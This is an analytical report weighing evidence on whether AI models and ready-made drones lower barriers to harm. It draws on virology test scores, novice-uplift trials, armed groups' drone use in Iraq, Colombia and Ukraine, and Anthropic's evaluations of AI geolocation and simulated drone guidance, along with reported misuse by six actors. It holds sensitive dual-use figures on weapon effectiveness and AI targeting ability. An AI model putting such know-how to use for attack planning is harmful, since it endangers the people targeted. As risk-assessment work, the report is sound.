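The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, consists of difficult troubleshooting questions about laboratory virology. Test-takers must pick every true statement from a list. When the test came out, the leading AI model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores about 61 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for the experts. However, SecureBio ran the model's test with some safeguards switched off and left out questions it refused to answer.

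The experts' low score makes the test hard to interpret. They answered only about one question in five correctly, yet they are working virologists. In a laboratory they can try something, look at the result and ask a colleague, and most of their problems are easier than the ones in the test. A model that scores nearly three times as high is therefore not necessarily three times as useful in a laboratory. The model also got about two in five questions wrong, so it could be an unreliable adviser on hard problems even though it beat almost every expert on the test.

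### From planning exercises to the 2026 study

Early studies of people using AI for such tasks were planning exercises. In a 2024 red-team exercise (a test in which people play the attacker), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had teams write plans for a biological attack with or without a chatbot. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI's test from the same year found only small gains, which could have been due to chance. Both studies used models that are now obsolete. Nobody had to carry out a plan, so neither study is evidence for or against a physical barrier.

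Later models did better. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials in 2025 found notable gains for novices, and that these results contributed to stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They criticise earlier trials of this kind for testing one model at a time, sometimes with only eight to ten people.

Their own study had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult several models and compare their answers.

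After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to over 17 per cent with AI. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds; novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. On a molecular biology test, experts scored higher than novices with AI, by 32.5 per cent to 25.3 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, so their scores probably understate what they could do at work.

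The study has other weaknesses. All the results on written questions come from the same ten people, and a few participants found questions from two of the public tests online.

AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, a long virology exercise, where the AI group scored 53.4 per cent and the internet group 58.2. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed AI's advantage in finding it. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from finding information, the part of the work furthest from hands-on laboratory work. This explanation is tentative, because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

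Active Site's novices used models of the same generation. If written test scores predicted laboratory performance, beginners who can outscore virologists should do well in the laboratory, but very few of Active Site's novices completed the core sequence. Active Site's pooled estimate of a 1.4-fold gain is far below the gain on written tasks. The participants and tasks differed, and the two estimates are uncertain enough that a true gain of about 2.5-fold is just compatible with both. The central estimates still suggest that written results greatly overstated the help novices got in the laboratory.

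Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be lowering the barrier of specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge. Their results support the claim about expertise, at least on written tests, but are much weaker evidence about tacit knowledge because nobody in the study handled a sample. The researchers also regard the effect in a wet lab as an open question.

### Tests closer to the bench

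Some test developers now try to imitate laboratory work more closely. Liu, Ho and colleagues object in *LifeSciBench* that most biology tests ask narrow questions of pure knowledge, whereas real research is often ambiguous. Singhal argues in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that a textbook can explain a technique but cannot teach someone to work out why it failed. His company, the laboratory software firm Benchling, has built a test from thousands of real experiments. Turner describes an OpenAI test in which a model must predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet published, so the model cannot remember the answers.

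OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026. OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, compiled its 100 routine tasks from real experiments. The model receives raw results, such as microscope images, photographs of culture plates and instrument readings. It has to read them, spot errors and judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

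GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7 per cent of the available marks when allowed a lot of computation per task, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8 per cent. In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two patterns of results but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong sample. In another, it missed some bacterial colonies and counted empty spots as colonies. These errors partly cancelled out, but its total was still about 12 per cent too high. OpenAI warns that a better score does not make a model's judgement reliable in a laboratory.

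An AI assistant that could reliably interpret experimental results would give a beginner some of the help a mentor provides. BioBasicsBench measures progress towards such an assistant, but its images and readings come from other people's experiments, and a novice's own first results may be too poor to interpret.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests how well AI agents handle a later stage of the work, deciding what to do next. Their company, Gamow Labs, built 20 tasks from the records of real drug discovery and genomics research. (This test is separate from the older LAB-Bench.) The agent sees the information the scientists had when they made a decision, and must commit to a next step. Its answer is marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

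GPT-6 Astra, the best of five agents, met 40.8 per cent of the criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well. Together, the agents met 47 per cent of the criteria that involved identifying what something was, but only 21 per cent of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

These scores may be somewhat harsh, because a laboratory's decision is not always the best one available and an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative. There were also only twenty tasks, and Gamow Labs has a commercial interest in showing that models need more data of the kind it produces.

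In a follow-up, Reilly and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint on each of five decisions that every agent had got wrong. Each hint pointed to evidence the model already had, without stating the answer, and the model then got all five right. The people who wrote the hints knew the answers, and the model had only one run at each task. Even so, a model can evidently score low despite having knowledge that a better question would bring out. An experienced scientist might ask that question out of habit, whereas a novice may not realise there is anything to ask. The same score could therefore understate a model's value to an expert and overstate its value to a beginner.

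### Why good answers did not become good results

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gap between screen and bench, and each implies a different forecast for stronger models.

Written tests omit physical skill, so a high score may not measure the ability to do laboratory work. If this omission is the main reason tests predict laboratory performance poorly, scores will keep rising while novices' success in the laboratory hardly changes. The popularity of YouTube among participants in the Active Site trial supports this view.

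A lack of manual skill alone does not explain the differences between tasks so well, because AI users had their clearest advantage in cell culture, which depends heavily on technique, and no advantage in cloning, which began with planning on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get correct answers for cloning.

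A gap can also appear when machines do the physical work. In AI Scientists' Last Exam, another test from November 2026, seven models proposed simple chemistry experiments and automated equipment carried them out. DeepTech深科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimising experiments in simulation but 16.46 with real equipment. The models had to deal with noisy measurements and, in some runs, with equipment that had gone out of adjustment without warning. One model detected a change but kept combining data from before and after it. Written tests therefore leave out some engineering problems that even a person with excellent technique would face.

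The second explanation is that novices may not know what to ask, or may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, since their participants often did worse than the models they were using. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2 per cent, nearly twice as much as novices with AI. Participants were also poor judges of their own answers. When those with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. Confident mistakes matter more in a laboratory than in a written test because they can waste days of work.

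Trained people can do more with a model's suggestions than untrained people can. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that a harmless, routine procedure became 79 times as efficient when scientists made changes that GPT-5 proposed. This shows that a model's written advice can work in the laboratory when trained people follow it, but it is one selected success and does not show how much AI helps scientists on average.

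If users are the main problem, stronger models will help experts first. They will help novices to the extent that their answers need less checking and they can handle vague questions, which Rodriguez and colleagues found 2026 models do better. Novices may also gain by trusting the models more. In the computer-based study, participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, although deferring would hurt anyone whose model was wrong.

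The third explanation is that the models gave wrong advice, as the reanalysis of the cloning task found for many participants. Active Site had chosen its models partly for their high scores on written tests, including one about cloning, but those scores did not predict good advice even for the part of the task that participants did on a computer. A test question usually contains everything needed to answer it, while a beginner may leave out an important detail. It is therefore hard to tell whether bad advice or a bad question caused a failure, and some failures probably involved both.

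If wrong advice was the main obstacle, uplift could rise quickly, because accuracy is what developers improve most readily. But the gains would slow once most of the remaining failures occurred in the physical work. Suppose a novice gets sound advice half the time, follows it correctly 80 per cent of the time and then has a 40 per cent chance of carrying out the work successfully. The overall chance of success is 16 per cent. Raising the share of sound advice to 95 per cent nearly doubles that chance, to about 30 per cent, but perfect advice would raise it only to 32 per cent. Laboratory performance could therefore improve a lot after one rise in written scores and hardly at all after the next.

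A trial on harmless tasks could help separate the three explanations. Some novices would receive a correct plan from an expert, others would ask an AI model for one, and a group of trained people would use the same model. If novices failed even with the expert's plan, lack of skill would be the most likely cause. If novices succeeded with the expert's plan but failed with the model, the trained group's results would help show whether the problem was the model or how novices used it.

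## Do ready-made drones remove the integration barrier?

A novice in a laboratory has to get every stage of the work right, but someone who buys a drone gets parts that the manufacturer has already made work together and tested. If system integration is what makes physical harm difficult, a mass-produced drone that people can learn to fly in weeks should remove much of the difficulty.

Ready-made drones seem to have removed the integration barrier for many armed groups. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025), a review by an organisation that records political violence around the world, counts 469 non-state armed groups that had attacked with drones in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. But the total includes groups that attacked only once, so it is better evidence that drone attacks are easy to start than that they are easy to sustain.

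The bread-making machine that Collins and Ribeiro tested produced loaves without a baker because the people around it did the work it could not. An armed drone also depends on the people around it. If they still have a lot to do, a ready-made drone shifts the integration barrier from building the drone to organising the people who use it.

### The Islamic State's programme

In October 2016 an Islamic State drone exploded and killed two Kurdish soldiers, the group's first killing by drone according to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. By January 2017 the group was publishing film of nearly a dozen drone attacks. In one 24-hour period early that year it flew 70 drones, and the Iraqi offensive "nearly came to a screeching halt", according to an American general quoted by VICE. The programme peaked in spring 2017, according to the Combating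 Terrorism Center, about half a year after the first killing, whereas Soviet scientists had needed five years to move one anthrax process to Stepnogorsk.

The comparison makes the drone programme look slightly better than it was, because the group had been buying and flying drones before it killed anyone with one. The group's films also exaggerated how well the drones worked. The Combating Terrorism Center points out that they left out the attacks that missed and the drones that American and Iraqi forces shot down.

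Islamic State's drone flights involved a good deal of office work. A researcher in Iraq recovered 21 of the group's internal documents, which C4ISRNET (2017) sorts into reports on drone use, equipment lists and purchase requests, receipts, and permission forms. Two brothers with companies in three countries shaped the programme. The main study of it is Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018). Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, investigated the group's purchases. Al Jundi's *The Islamic State and Drones* reports that the known purchases seemed too few for the number of missions in 2017, so the group probably had other suppliers as well.

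By July 2018 the threat had shrunk considerably, along with the group's power in general. Shops still sold drones, and surviving members presumably still knew how to fly them, but the group had lost territory, money and staff. This suggests that organisation had been the limiting factor, although the group's opponents had also become better at dealing with drones by then, which may explain part of the decline.

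None of this needed modern AI. The Islamic State's drone use peaked more than five years before ChatGPT appeared, and it relied on aircraft designed for photographers and hobbyists. Manufacturing lowered the barrier in this case, and any uplift from AI has to be compared with what armed groups could already do without it.

### From one attack to hundreds

On 4 August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas while President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela was speaking. Maduro was unhurt, but the government reported seven injured soldiers. It announced the first arrests the next day. A small group without territory or an army had got armed drones close to a head of state, which is more than one would expect from most accounts of a durable hardware barrier. But the group missed its target and had no chance to learn from the failure and try again.

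In Colombia, armed groups were able to keep trying until they could attack effectively with drones. They include the National Liberation Army (ELN) and factions of the FARC that rejected or abandoned the 2016 peace agreement. According to UNMAS (2026), the UN's mine action service, these groups have used drones for surveillance since 2018 and with explosives since 2019. They achieved little for several years, but the Ministry of Defence then recorded 61 effective attacks in 2024 and 333 in 2025.

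ACLED's figures, which The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) sets beside the ministry's, are lower for 2024 and 2025 and rise less steeply, though they still almost quadruple between those two years:

| Year | ACLED | Ministry of Defence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 38 | 61 |
| 2025 | 149 | 333 |

Part of the gap comes from how the two sources count. ACLED counts events, and it records a gun battle that includes a drone strike as a single battle. The ministry counts attacks that struck a target or caused damage, according to Latin America Reports' *Colombia’s top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones*.

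The increase has continued in 2026. The UN's *Ataques con Sistemas Aéreos No Tripulados (UAS) con Artefactos Explosivos en Colombia* (2026) reports a rise of 146 per cent for January to May, and its figures by department add up to 121 attacks. That is fewer per month than the ministry recorded in 2025, so the two series probably count different things. Each is useful for its trend, but comparing a number from one with a number from the other could wrongly suggest that attacks are falling.

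About five years passed between the first explosive use of drones in Colombia and the sharp rise in such use. Drones were on sale throughout, so if the product alone had removed the barrier, the rise would probably have come sooner. Groups may have needed that time to learn and to set up supply, or they may have had little interest until they saw how drones were being used in Ukraine. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center describes terrorist use of drones in general as relatively stable, with bursts of rapid innovation, and argues that the barriers to entry keep falling. The Colombian figures fit that description well, and they show why a few quiet years are poor evidence that a barrier is still effective.

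Africa has had far fewer drone attacks. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 by insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024, and two groups based in Mali carried out more than half of them. One of them, the jihadist group JNIM, has used drones in more than 100 cases of violence in three years, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026). The Islamic State's West African branch has had ten recorded drone attacks since 2014. These groups could all buy much the same drones, so the drones themselves do not explain such large differences. Organisation, money, local suppliers and how much each group wanted to use drones probably all explain some of the difference.

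ACLED also lists transnational cartels among the 469 groups and Mexico among the 17 or more countries where non-state groups used drones in 2025. Its review does not count cartel attacks separately, so readers cannot tell from it whether criminal groups are closer to JNIM or to the many groups that have tried drones only a few times.

### How often a drone reaches its target

Armed groups seldom publish their failures, so the war in Ukraine is a better source of evidence on how reliable drones are. Soldiers on both sides use them every day, and some have talked openly about the results. Most of the published reliability rates are for the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera.

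Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on an FPV drone team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025 and kept count of its results. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43 per cent of the team's flights hit the intended target and worked as they should. The rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if the count includes missions the team had to decline. These figures imply that the team declined between 30 per cent and just over half of the missions requested.

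Enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31 per cent of flights. Ukrainian jamming and interference from other drones accounted for about 6 per cent more, and on roughly another 10 per cent the drone reached the target but the equipment then failed. Other causes, including operator error, accounted for about 10 per cent. Even experienced pilots often missed or crashed. About a quarter of the drones also had a fault that prevented take-off, and bad weather or darkness could rule out flying.

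Other estimates are mostly lower. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, wrote in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target. A Ukrainian officer quoted in 112.ua's *Half of Ukrainian drones do not reach their target* considers a success rate of 30 to 35 per cent normal for drone operators. The lowest estimate comes from a Russian front-line unit, which told the newspaper *Izvestia* that 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones in its sector never arrived, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*.

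National totals for June 2026 give a rough upper limit on the success rate of Ukraine's FPV drones. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launched about 301,000 FPV drones that month and that Ukraine launched 50 per cent more, or about 450,000. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) reports 200,218 verified strikes in June by drones of all types. If FPV drones had made all of those strikes, their verified success rate would have been about 44 per cent. The true rate must be lower, unless many hits went unverified.

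| Source | What the figure covers | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Jajcay | Flights by one team | 43% |
| Jajcay | All missions requested of that team | 20–30% |
| Watling and Reynolds | Ukrainian FPV drones reaching a target | 20–40% |
| 112.ua | What one officer considers normal | 30–35% |
| EurAsian Times | One sector, according to a Russian unit | 10% |
| June 2026 totals | All Ukrainian FPV launches | At most about 44% |

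Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Jajcay gives two figures for the same team in the same months, and one is up to twice the other. Counting every drone delivered to the team would give a third figure, because a quarter of them could not take off.

"Success" also has several meanings. A drone can reach a target without hitting it, or hit it without doing much damage. Watling and Reynolds found that most FPV drones that struck an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it. Most of Jajcay's missions were against targets that another weapon had already hit, and fewer than 10 per cent did something only an FPV drone could do. Of all these figures, the last is the closest to a measure of uplift, because it compares the drone with what the soldiers could have done without it. The comparison would be different for an armed group that lacked an army's other weapons.

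Conditions also vary, because jamming is heavy in some sectors and light in others, pilots differ in skill, and equipment changes from month to month. Army Technology mentions a newer type of drone that reportedly misses up to 80 per cent of the time. Finally, the people who supply the figures have their own interests. The Russian unit's job was to stop drones, so a high failure rate made it look good. Ukrainian units earn points for each verified strike, which gives them a reason to report as many as they can. Jajcay had less to gain from a high or low failure rate, but he saw only one team.

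Outside the most heavily jammed sectors, an army's FPV drones seem to succeed between one time in five and a little under one time in two. Nobody has a comparable figure for armed groups. Grey Dynamics' *Colombia Drone Warfare*, an assessment by a private intelligence company, reports 418 verified strikes in Colombia between 2024 and early 2026, and 8,395 attempted attacks. This would be a success rate of 5 per cent, but the two numbers come from different sources, and some of the "attempts" may have been sightings. If the rate is even roughly right, Colombian groups fail much more often than Ukrainian soldiers do.

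### What the buyer still has to supply

How much integration work is left to the user depends on who made the drone. A consumer camera drone leaves the factory ready to fly. Many of the FPV drones in Jajcay's account came from small assembly lines, each with its own methods, and one military unit might receive drones from several of them. A quarter of the drones arrived unfit to fly, as one would expect if the integration had been rushed. The soldiers could repair some of these and stripped many of the rest for spares, so they had to deal at the front with engineering problems that a better manufacturer would have solved.

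Flying a drone takes practice, however good the drone is. The standard Ukrainian course lasts about five weeks, but Jajcay doubts that is enough and thinks a really good pilot needs months. Most of the pilots he met had skipped the course and learned on the job. SecureBio similarly estimates that people learn the basics of laboratory work much sooner than they develop judgement. An army or a group that controls territory can accept losing drones while its pilots learn, but somebody hiding in a city has a harder time practising.

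The pilot also has support from other people. Jajcay's pilots relied on a navigator and on colleagues who watched the target from elsewhere. The Australian Army Research Centre observes that drones have created new specialist military roles, such as pilots, electronic warfare teams and image analysts. It argues that drones expand the human part of war, although many people had expected them to shrink it.

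Armed groups also lack a supply system like Ukraine's. Ukraine has more than 160 companies making FPV drones, which together can produce over eight million a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, attribute the country's success to cooperation between soldiers, start-ups, volunteers and government agencies, which allows a new product to reach the front within weeks. The Islamic State handled supply on a small scale through purchase requests and receipts, and Colombian groups evidently have some arrangement that works.

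Speed matters because a finished product needs further changes when someone is trying to defeat it. Army Technology reports that even the best drones can become useless within a few weeks as the other side adapts. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, conclude from Ukraine's ground robots that innovation lies in the capacity to adapt rather than in any one design. They likewise find that command software's ability to connect many systems and filter their reports matters more than the performance of any single platform. Users therefore have to keep redoing part of the integration that the factory did.

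To do that, an organisation has to learn from its losses. Ukraine's points system partly serves this purpose. The ministry learns from verified strikes which units and technologies do best, and successful units can exchange their points for more equipment. The Islamic State's written reports on drone use may have served a similar purpose. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's terms, this is communal knowledge, and it is probably what the group lost most completely when it lost its territory.

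Yet drone attacks can succeed with less organisation than Ukraine's. Colombia's armed groups raised their effective attacks more than fivefold in a year without 160 companies supporting them, and their attacks spread from 12 municipalities to 41. They face less jamming than soldiers in the Donbas do, and they can choose when to attack. How much organisation a group needs depends on who is trying to stop it and how often it wants to succeed. A single attack takes little, hundreds a year take a functioning group with money and people, and only a state at war has so far managed hundreds of thousands a month.

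### Whether cheap attempts make up for failure

Unreliable weapons can still do a great deal of harm if the user can afford to keep trying. The average cost of a hit is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. Jajcay puts the materials for one flight at about $500, so at his 43 per cent success rate a hit costs about $1,200. At the Russian unit's 10 per cent, a hit would cost about $5,000, which an army can still easily afford.

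Drones have remained effective despite failure rates of this size. The share of casualties they cause rose from less than 10 per cent in 2022 to as much as 80 per cent in 2025, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Horowitz and colleagues give a range of 75 to 85 per cent for the front line.

Some of the claimed costs are probably too low to be typical. DroneXL (2026), summarising a profile in *The Economist*, gives a figure of $878 in materials per kill for the forces under Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone troops. But if Ukraine launched about 450,000 FPV drones in June 2026 and Russia lost about 39,300 soldiers killed or wounded that month, there were at least 11 launches for each casualty. At $500 a launch, each casualty cost more than $5,000. Brovdi's units may be much better than average, and many drones target vehicles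 and equipment. Both figures are small compared with the cost of most weapons, but they leave out pilots' pay, training and the other costs of keeping the drones flying.

Defenders can make repeated attacks less worthwhile. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Ukraine intercepted 83 per cent of Russia's long-range drones in January 2026, and 751 got past. In February it intercepted 87 per cent, and 658 got past. Russia therefore launched about 15 per cent more drones in February, but about 12 per cent fewer got past because the interception rate was higher. Still, 658 is a large number, and only a state could have launched the roughly 5,000 drones it took to get that many through.

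Money seldom limits how many attempts a small group can make. The men behind the Caracas attack could presumably have afforded a third drone, but it would have been too dangerous for them to be in Caracas a week later. A low price per attempt helps much less when every attempt risks discovery, as in the earlier arithmetic of repeated tries. An army can tolerate a failure rate of 60 or 70 per cent, but that rate is a serious obstacle for someone who will get only one chance.

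Threat models therefore cannot apply battlefield success rates to a lone attacker. The Ukrainian rates come from teams that fly every day, have support and are past their beginners' mistakes. An untrained person would probably do worse on a first flight, but without jamming or gunfire might avoid the most common cause of failure in Jajcay's count. There is no good published evidence on which effect is larger.

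### Why each attack harms few people

Colombia's Ministry of Defence recorded 20 people killed and 297 injured by drones in 2025, according to Al Jazeera's *Hear them before I see them*. The ministry counted 333 effective attacks, which works out to about one death per 17 attacks and just under one injury per attack. That count excludes attacks that hit nothing, so the toll per attempt is lower still. The Colombian army's figures also show a low toll per attack. The EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, quotes the army as reporting more than 350 attacks in a year and a half, with 15 members of the security forces killed and 170 wounded.

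A single attack can be much deadlier than the average. AFP's *Six Colombian soldiers killed in guerrilla attack* (2025) reports that the ELN attacked a military base with drones and explosives in December 2025, killing six soldiers and wounding more than two dozen. If the ministry attributed all six deaths to drones, this attack accounts for nearly a third of the year's total. It is among the deadliest drone attacks recorded in Colombia, but it is far smaller than what people mean by a catastrophe.

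Drone strikes have caused many casualties in Ukraine, but the average harm per strike is small there too. The Ministry of Defence counts about 193,500 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in just over a million verified strikes between January and mid-July 2026. That is roughly one soldier for every five strikes, partly because many of the targets were vehicles, radars and other equipment.

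A small drone can carry only a small load, and the damage does not spread afterwards the way an infection can spread to people who were nowhere near the attack. The harm from drones therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of successful flights. Most of the targets in Colombia have also been police, soldiers and rival groups, who expect attacks and take precautions.

At the Colombian rate, killing a thousand people would take almost 17,000 effective attacks, 50 times as many as all the country's armed groups carried out in 2025. A group attempting that many would face every organisational problem that ready-made drones seemed to remove. The estimate is crude because it assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones, and an average over many small attacks is a poor guide to how much harm the worst single attack could do.

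Drones add to violence that was already serious. ICRC's *Failure to respect rules of war deepened humanitarian crisis in Colombia* (2026) documented 965 people killed or injured by explosive devices in 2025, about three times the ministry's figure for drones, although the two counts may overlap. In May 2025, a 12-year-old boy and his mother died in Tibú when an explosive fell on their home during fighting between armed groups. Casualty figures also leave out the fear and psychological distress that UNMAS reports in communities where drones are in use.

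Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is consistent with this evidence if it is limited to mass-casualty weapons, but it does not hold as a general rule about hardware. Armed groups in at least 17 countries have overcome the integration problem for attacks that kill or injure a few people at a time by buying drones in which most of the integration was already done.

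## How far AI targeting and guidance software get towards a working weapon

Someone who buys a working drone still has to find a target and steer the drone to it. Armies use trained analysts, engineers and pilots for this, and the analysts and engineers do much of their work on computers, where AI is strongest. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tests how well AI models can do some of that work. Anthropic published it in September alongside its threat report, which describes how people have tried to use such abilities outside tests.

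### Locating a photograph

Intelligence agencies employ specialists to identify and locate people of interest. The work is slow and expensive, and Anthropic argues that this expense does much to protect people from being found, more than secrecy does. If AI makes the work cheap, it becomes worthwhile to look for more people.

In one test, models had to estimate where a photograph was taken from the image alone. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 km across 6,000 photographs. The top 0.01 per cent of players of GeoGuessr, an online game about guessing locations from street images, had a median error of 151 km on a similar task. Players in a much lower division were typically off by 1,714 km.

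The players and the models saw different pictures, so we can't conclude from these figures that the model is four times as good as a champion. Players could look around a street scene, while the models got a single still image from a more varied set. The testers had also removed photographs that gave no clue to their location. Memorization probably doesn't explain the result, because the models did about as well on newer photographs that could not have been in their training data.

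An error of 37 km can put somebody in the wrong city. The model placed 24 per cent of the photographs within a kilometre, but a user who doesn't know the answers can't easily tell which ones. In a test with written posts, which had a similar limit, at least one of six models placed 8 per cent of 1,697 social media users within a kilometre of home. Anthropic thinks about one in six of those successes were luck.

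These tests resemble searching for people in large cities more than pinpointing a position on a battlefield in near-real time, which the company leaves to future research. The clearest gain is the labour saved. In an exercise with invented social media accounts, a model took about 11 minutes to analyse material that a person would need two and a half hours just to read. This saving could matter a great deal to a state with more data than its analysts can handle, but much less to a lone attacker whose target is a public building.

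### Drone software in simulation

In the drone tests, models wrote software. The main test covered terminal guidance, the automatic steering of a drone during the last part of its flight to a target. It ran entirely in simulation, with the drone already in the air and the target already chosen.

Claude Opus 5, the best model at this task, struck a conspicuous parked vehicle in 80 per cent of launches, a moving one in 47 per cent and one that blended into its surroundings in 8 per cent. Across all nine settings, it struck the target in 20 per cent of 540 launches. No model consistently solved the hardest settings. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 5 at working out where photographs were taken but struck the target in only 13 per cent of launches overall, so a model's rank on one step of an attack does not reliably predict its rank on another.

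The overall figure depends heavily on which settings the testers chose. Each of the nine settings had 60 launches, so 20 per cent is about 108 strikes. About 99 of them came from four settings: the three above and one with a moving vehicle in more cluttered surroundings, where Opus 5 succeeded 30 per cent of the time. There were about nine strikes in the 300 launches across the other five settings. Including a few more easy settings would have made the model's average much higher.

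The 60 launches also provide less evidence than 60 independent launches would. Each model made five separate attempts at writing the software for a setting, with twelve launches per attempt, and could revise the program after each launch. Launches within an attempt therefore succeed or fail together to some extent. The average also includes early failures, so the finished program may have performed better than the average.

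Two other tests, on dropping a load and on navigation, had similar results. The best models nearly always succeeded in the easiest settings, but in the hardest settings the best success rate was 28 per cent for dropping a load and zero for navigation.

The 47 per cent for a moving vehicle comes from a simulation that left out most of the problems Jajcay's team had with real drones in the Donbas, so it is not directly comparable with the 43 per cent the team achieved. Jajcay counted whole flights, under jamming, and a quarter of his drones never took off.

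Anthropic calls its results a floor because the models worked without the internet or a human partner, and a motivated person using them would provide both. This reasoning is reasonable for software but does not carry over to weapons, because a program that does well in simulation may do much worse on a real aircraft. Anthropic also acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly, and the tests had no human participants.

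Models that people can download and run themselves were weaker. Kimi K3, a Chinese model of this kind, hit the parked vehicle in 15 per cent of launches and the target in 1.6 per cent of launches overall. Anthropic warns against treating the gap as protection because it expects such models to catch up.

### Why success in simulation may not carry over

The simulation-to-reality gap is the loss of performance when something that worked in simulation moves to real hardware. A simulator contains only the problems its designers thought to include, and software tuned to succeed in it can come to depend on its simplifications. Real parts differ slightly from one another, weather conditions occur that nobody modelled, and one small fault can make another worse.

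The gap between simulation and field testing affects learning as well as performance. A failed field test uses up equipment and time and may destroy the evidence of what went wrong, whereas a failed simulator run takes almost no time or equipment and leaves a complete record. Someone who can make a hundred attempts in an afternoon on a computer may manage one a month outdoors, so engineering problems slow the work again just when the software appears to be finished.

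Anthropic accepts that for engineering that has to work reliably on a battlefield, "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware". Its simulated images were much simpler than real ones, which made the task easier in some ways, but other features made it harder than in reality, so the results could be too high for one setting and too low for another. In the earlier chemistry test, a model's score fell from about 91 in simulation to 16 with real equipment. This shows that the loss can be very large, but nobody has published comparable figures for these drone programs.

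Anthropic still expects progress in simulation to translate into real improvements, for two reasons. The first is that the tests separate strong models from weak ones. This makes the tests useful for tracking progress, but it doesn't show how many real drones would hit their targets. The second is that people have already used Anthropic's models for this kind of work. These cases are better evidence because some involved hardware.

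GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* concludes that general-purpose AI cannot yet match human drone operators. The more capable models are too slow for many tasks and have not been shown to work reliably in varied conditions. They also need more computing power than a small drone can carry, and GovAI expects that models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. It advises the US military to keep training large numbers of pilots.

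GovAI's findings concern AI models that fly the drone themselves, so they do not contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic's models wrote a program in advance to fly the drone, which makes the limits on what a small drone can carry matter less. Both approaches may be unreliable in changing conditions.

Autonomous strikes with real hardware are possible, at least for professional developers. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it successfully, but it relied on a map drawn by a human. A single demonstration is little evidence of how often the system would work.

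### Six cases of weapons work

Anthropic's threat report describes six groups or individuals who used Claude for work on conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four used Claude to develop weapons software, and the other two used it for purchasing or intelligence.

| Country | Aim | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | A guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects | One field test, which appears to have failed |
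| Russia | A drone swarm | Tests in simulation, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| China | An anti-torpedo system | A specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the software |
| China | Planning software for electronic warfare | Twelve versions of the software |
| Russia | Goods with civilian and military uses, for defence customers | Purchasing documents, and one order described as already shipped |
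| China | Intelligence on a foreign directed-energy weapon | Briefings for officials |

Only the Yemeni group is known to have tested a physical weapon. The others did not necessarily fail, because AI could be useful to them without helping anyone build hardware. Planning software and briefings are finished products, and a supplier that wants a defence contract needs a good proposal long before it needs a working prototype.

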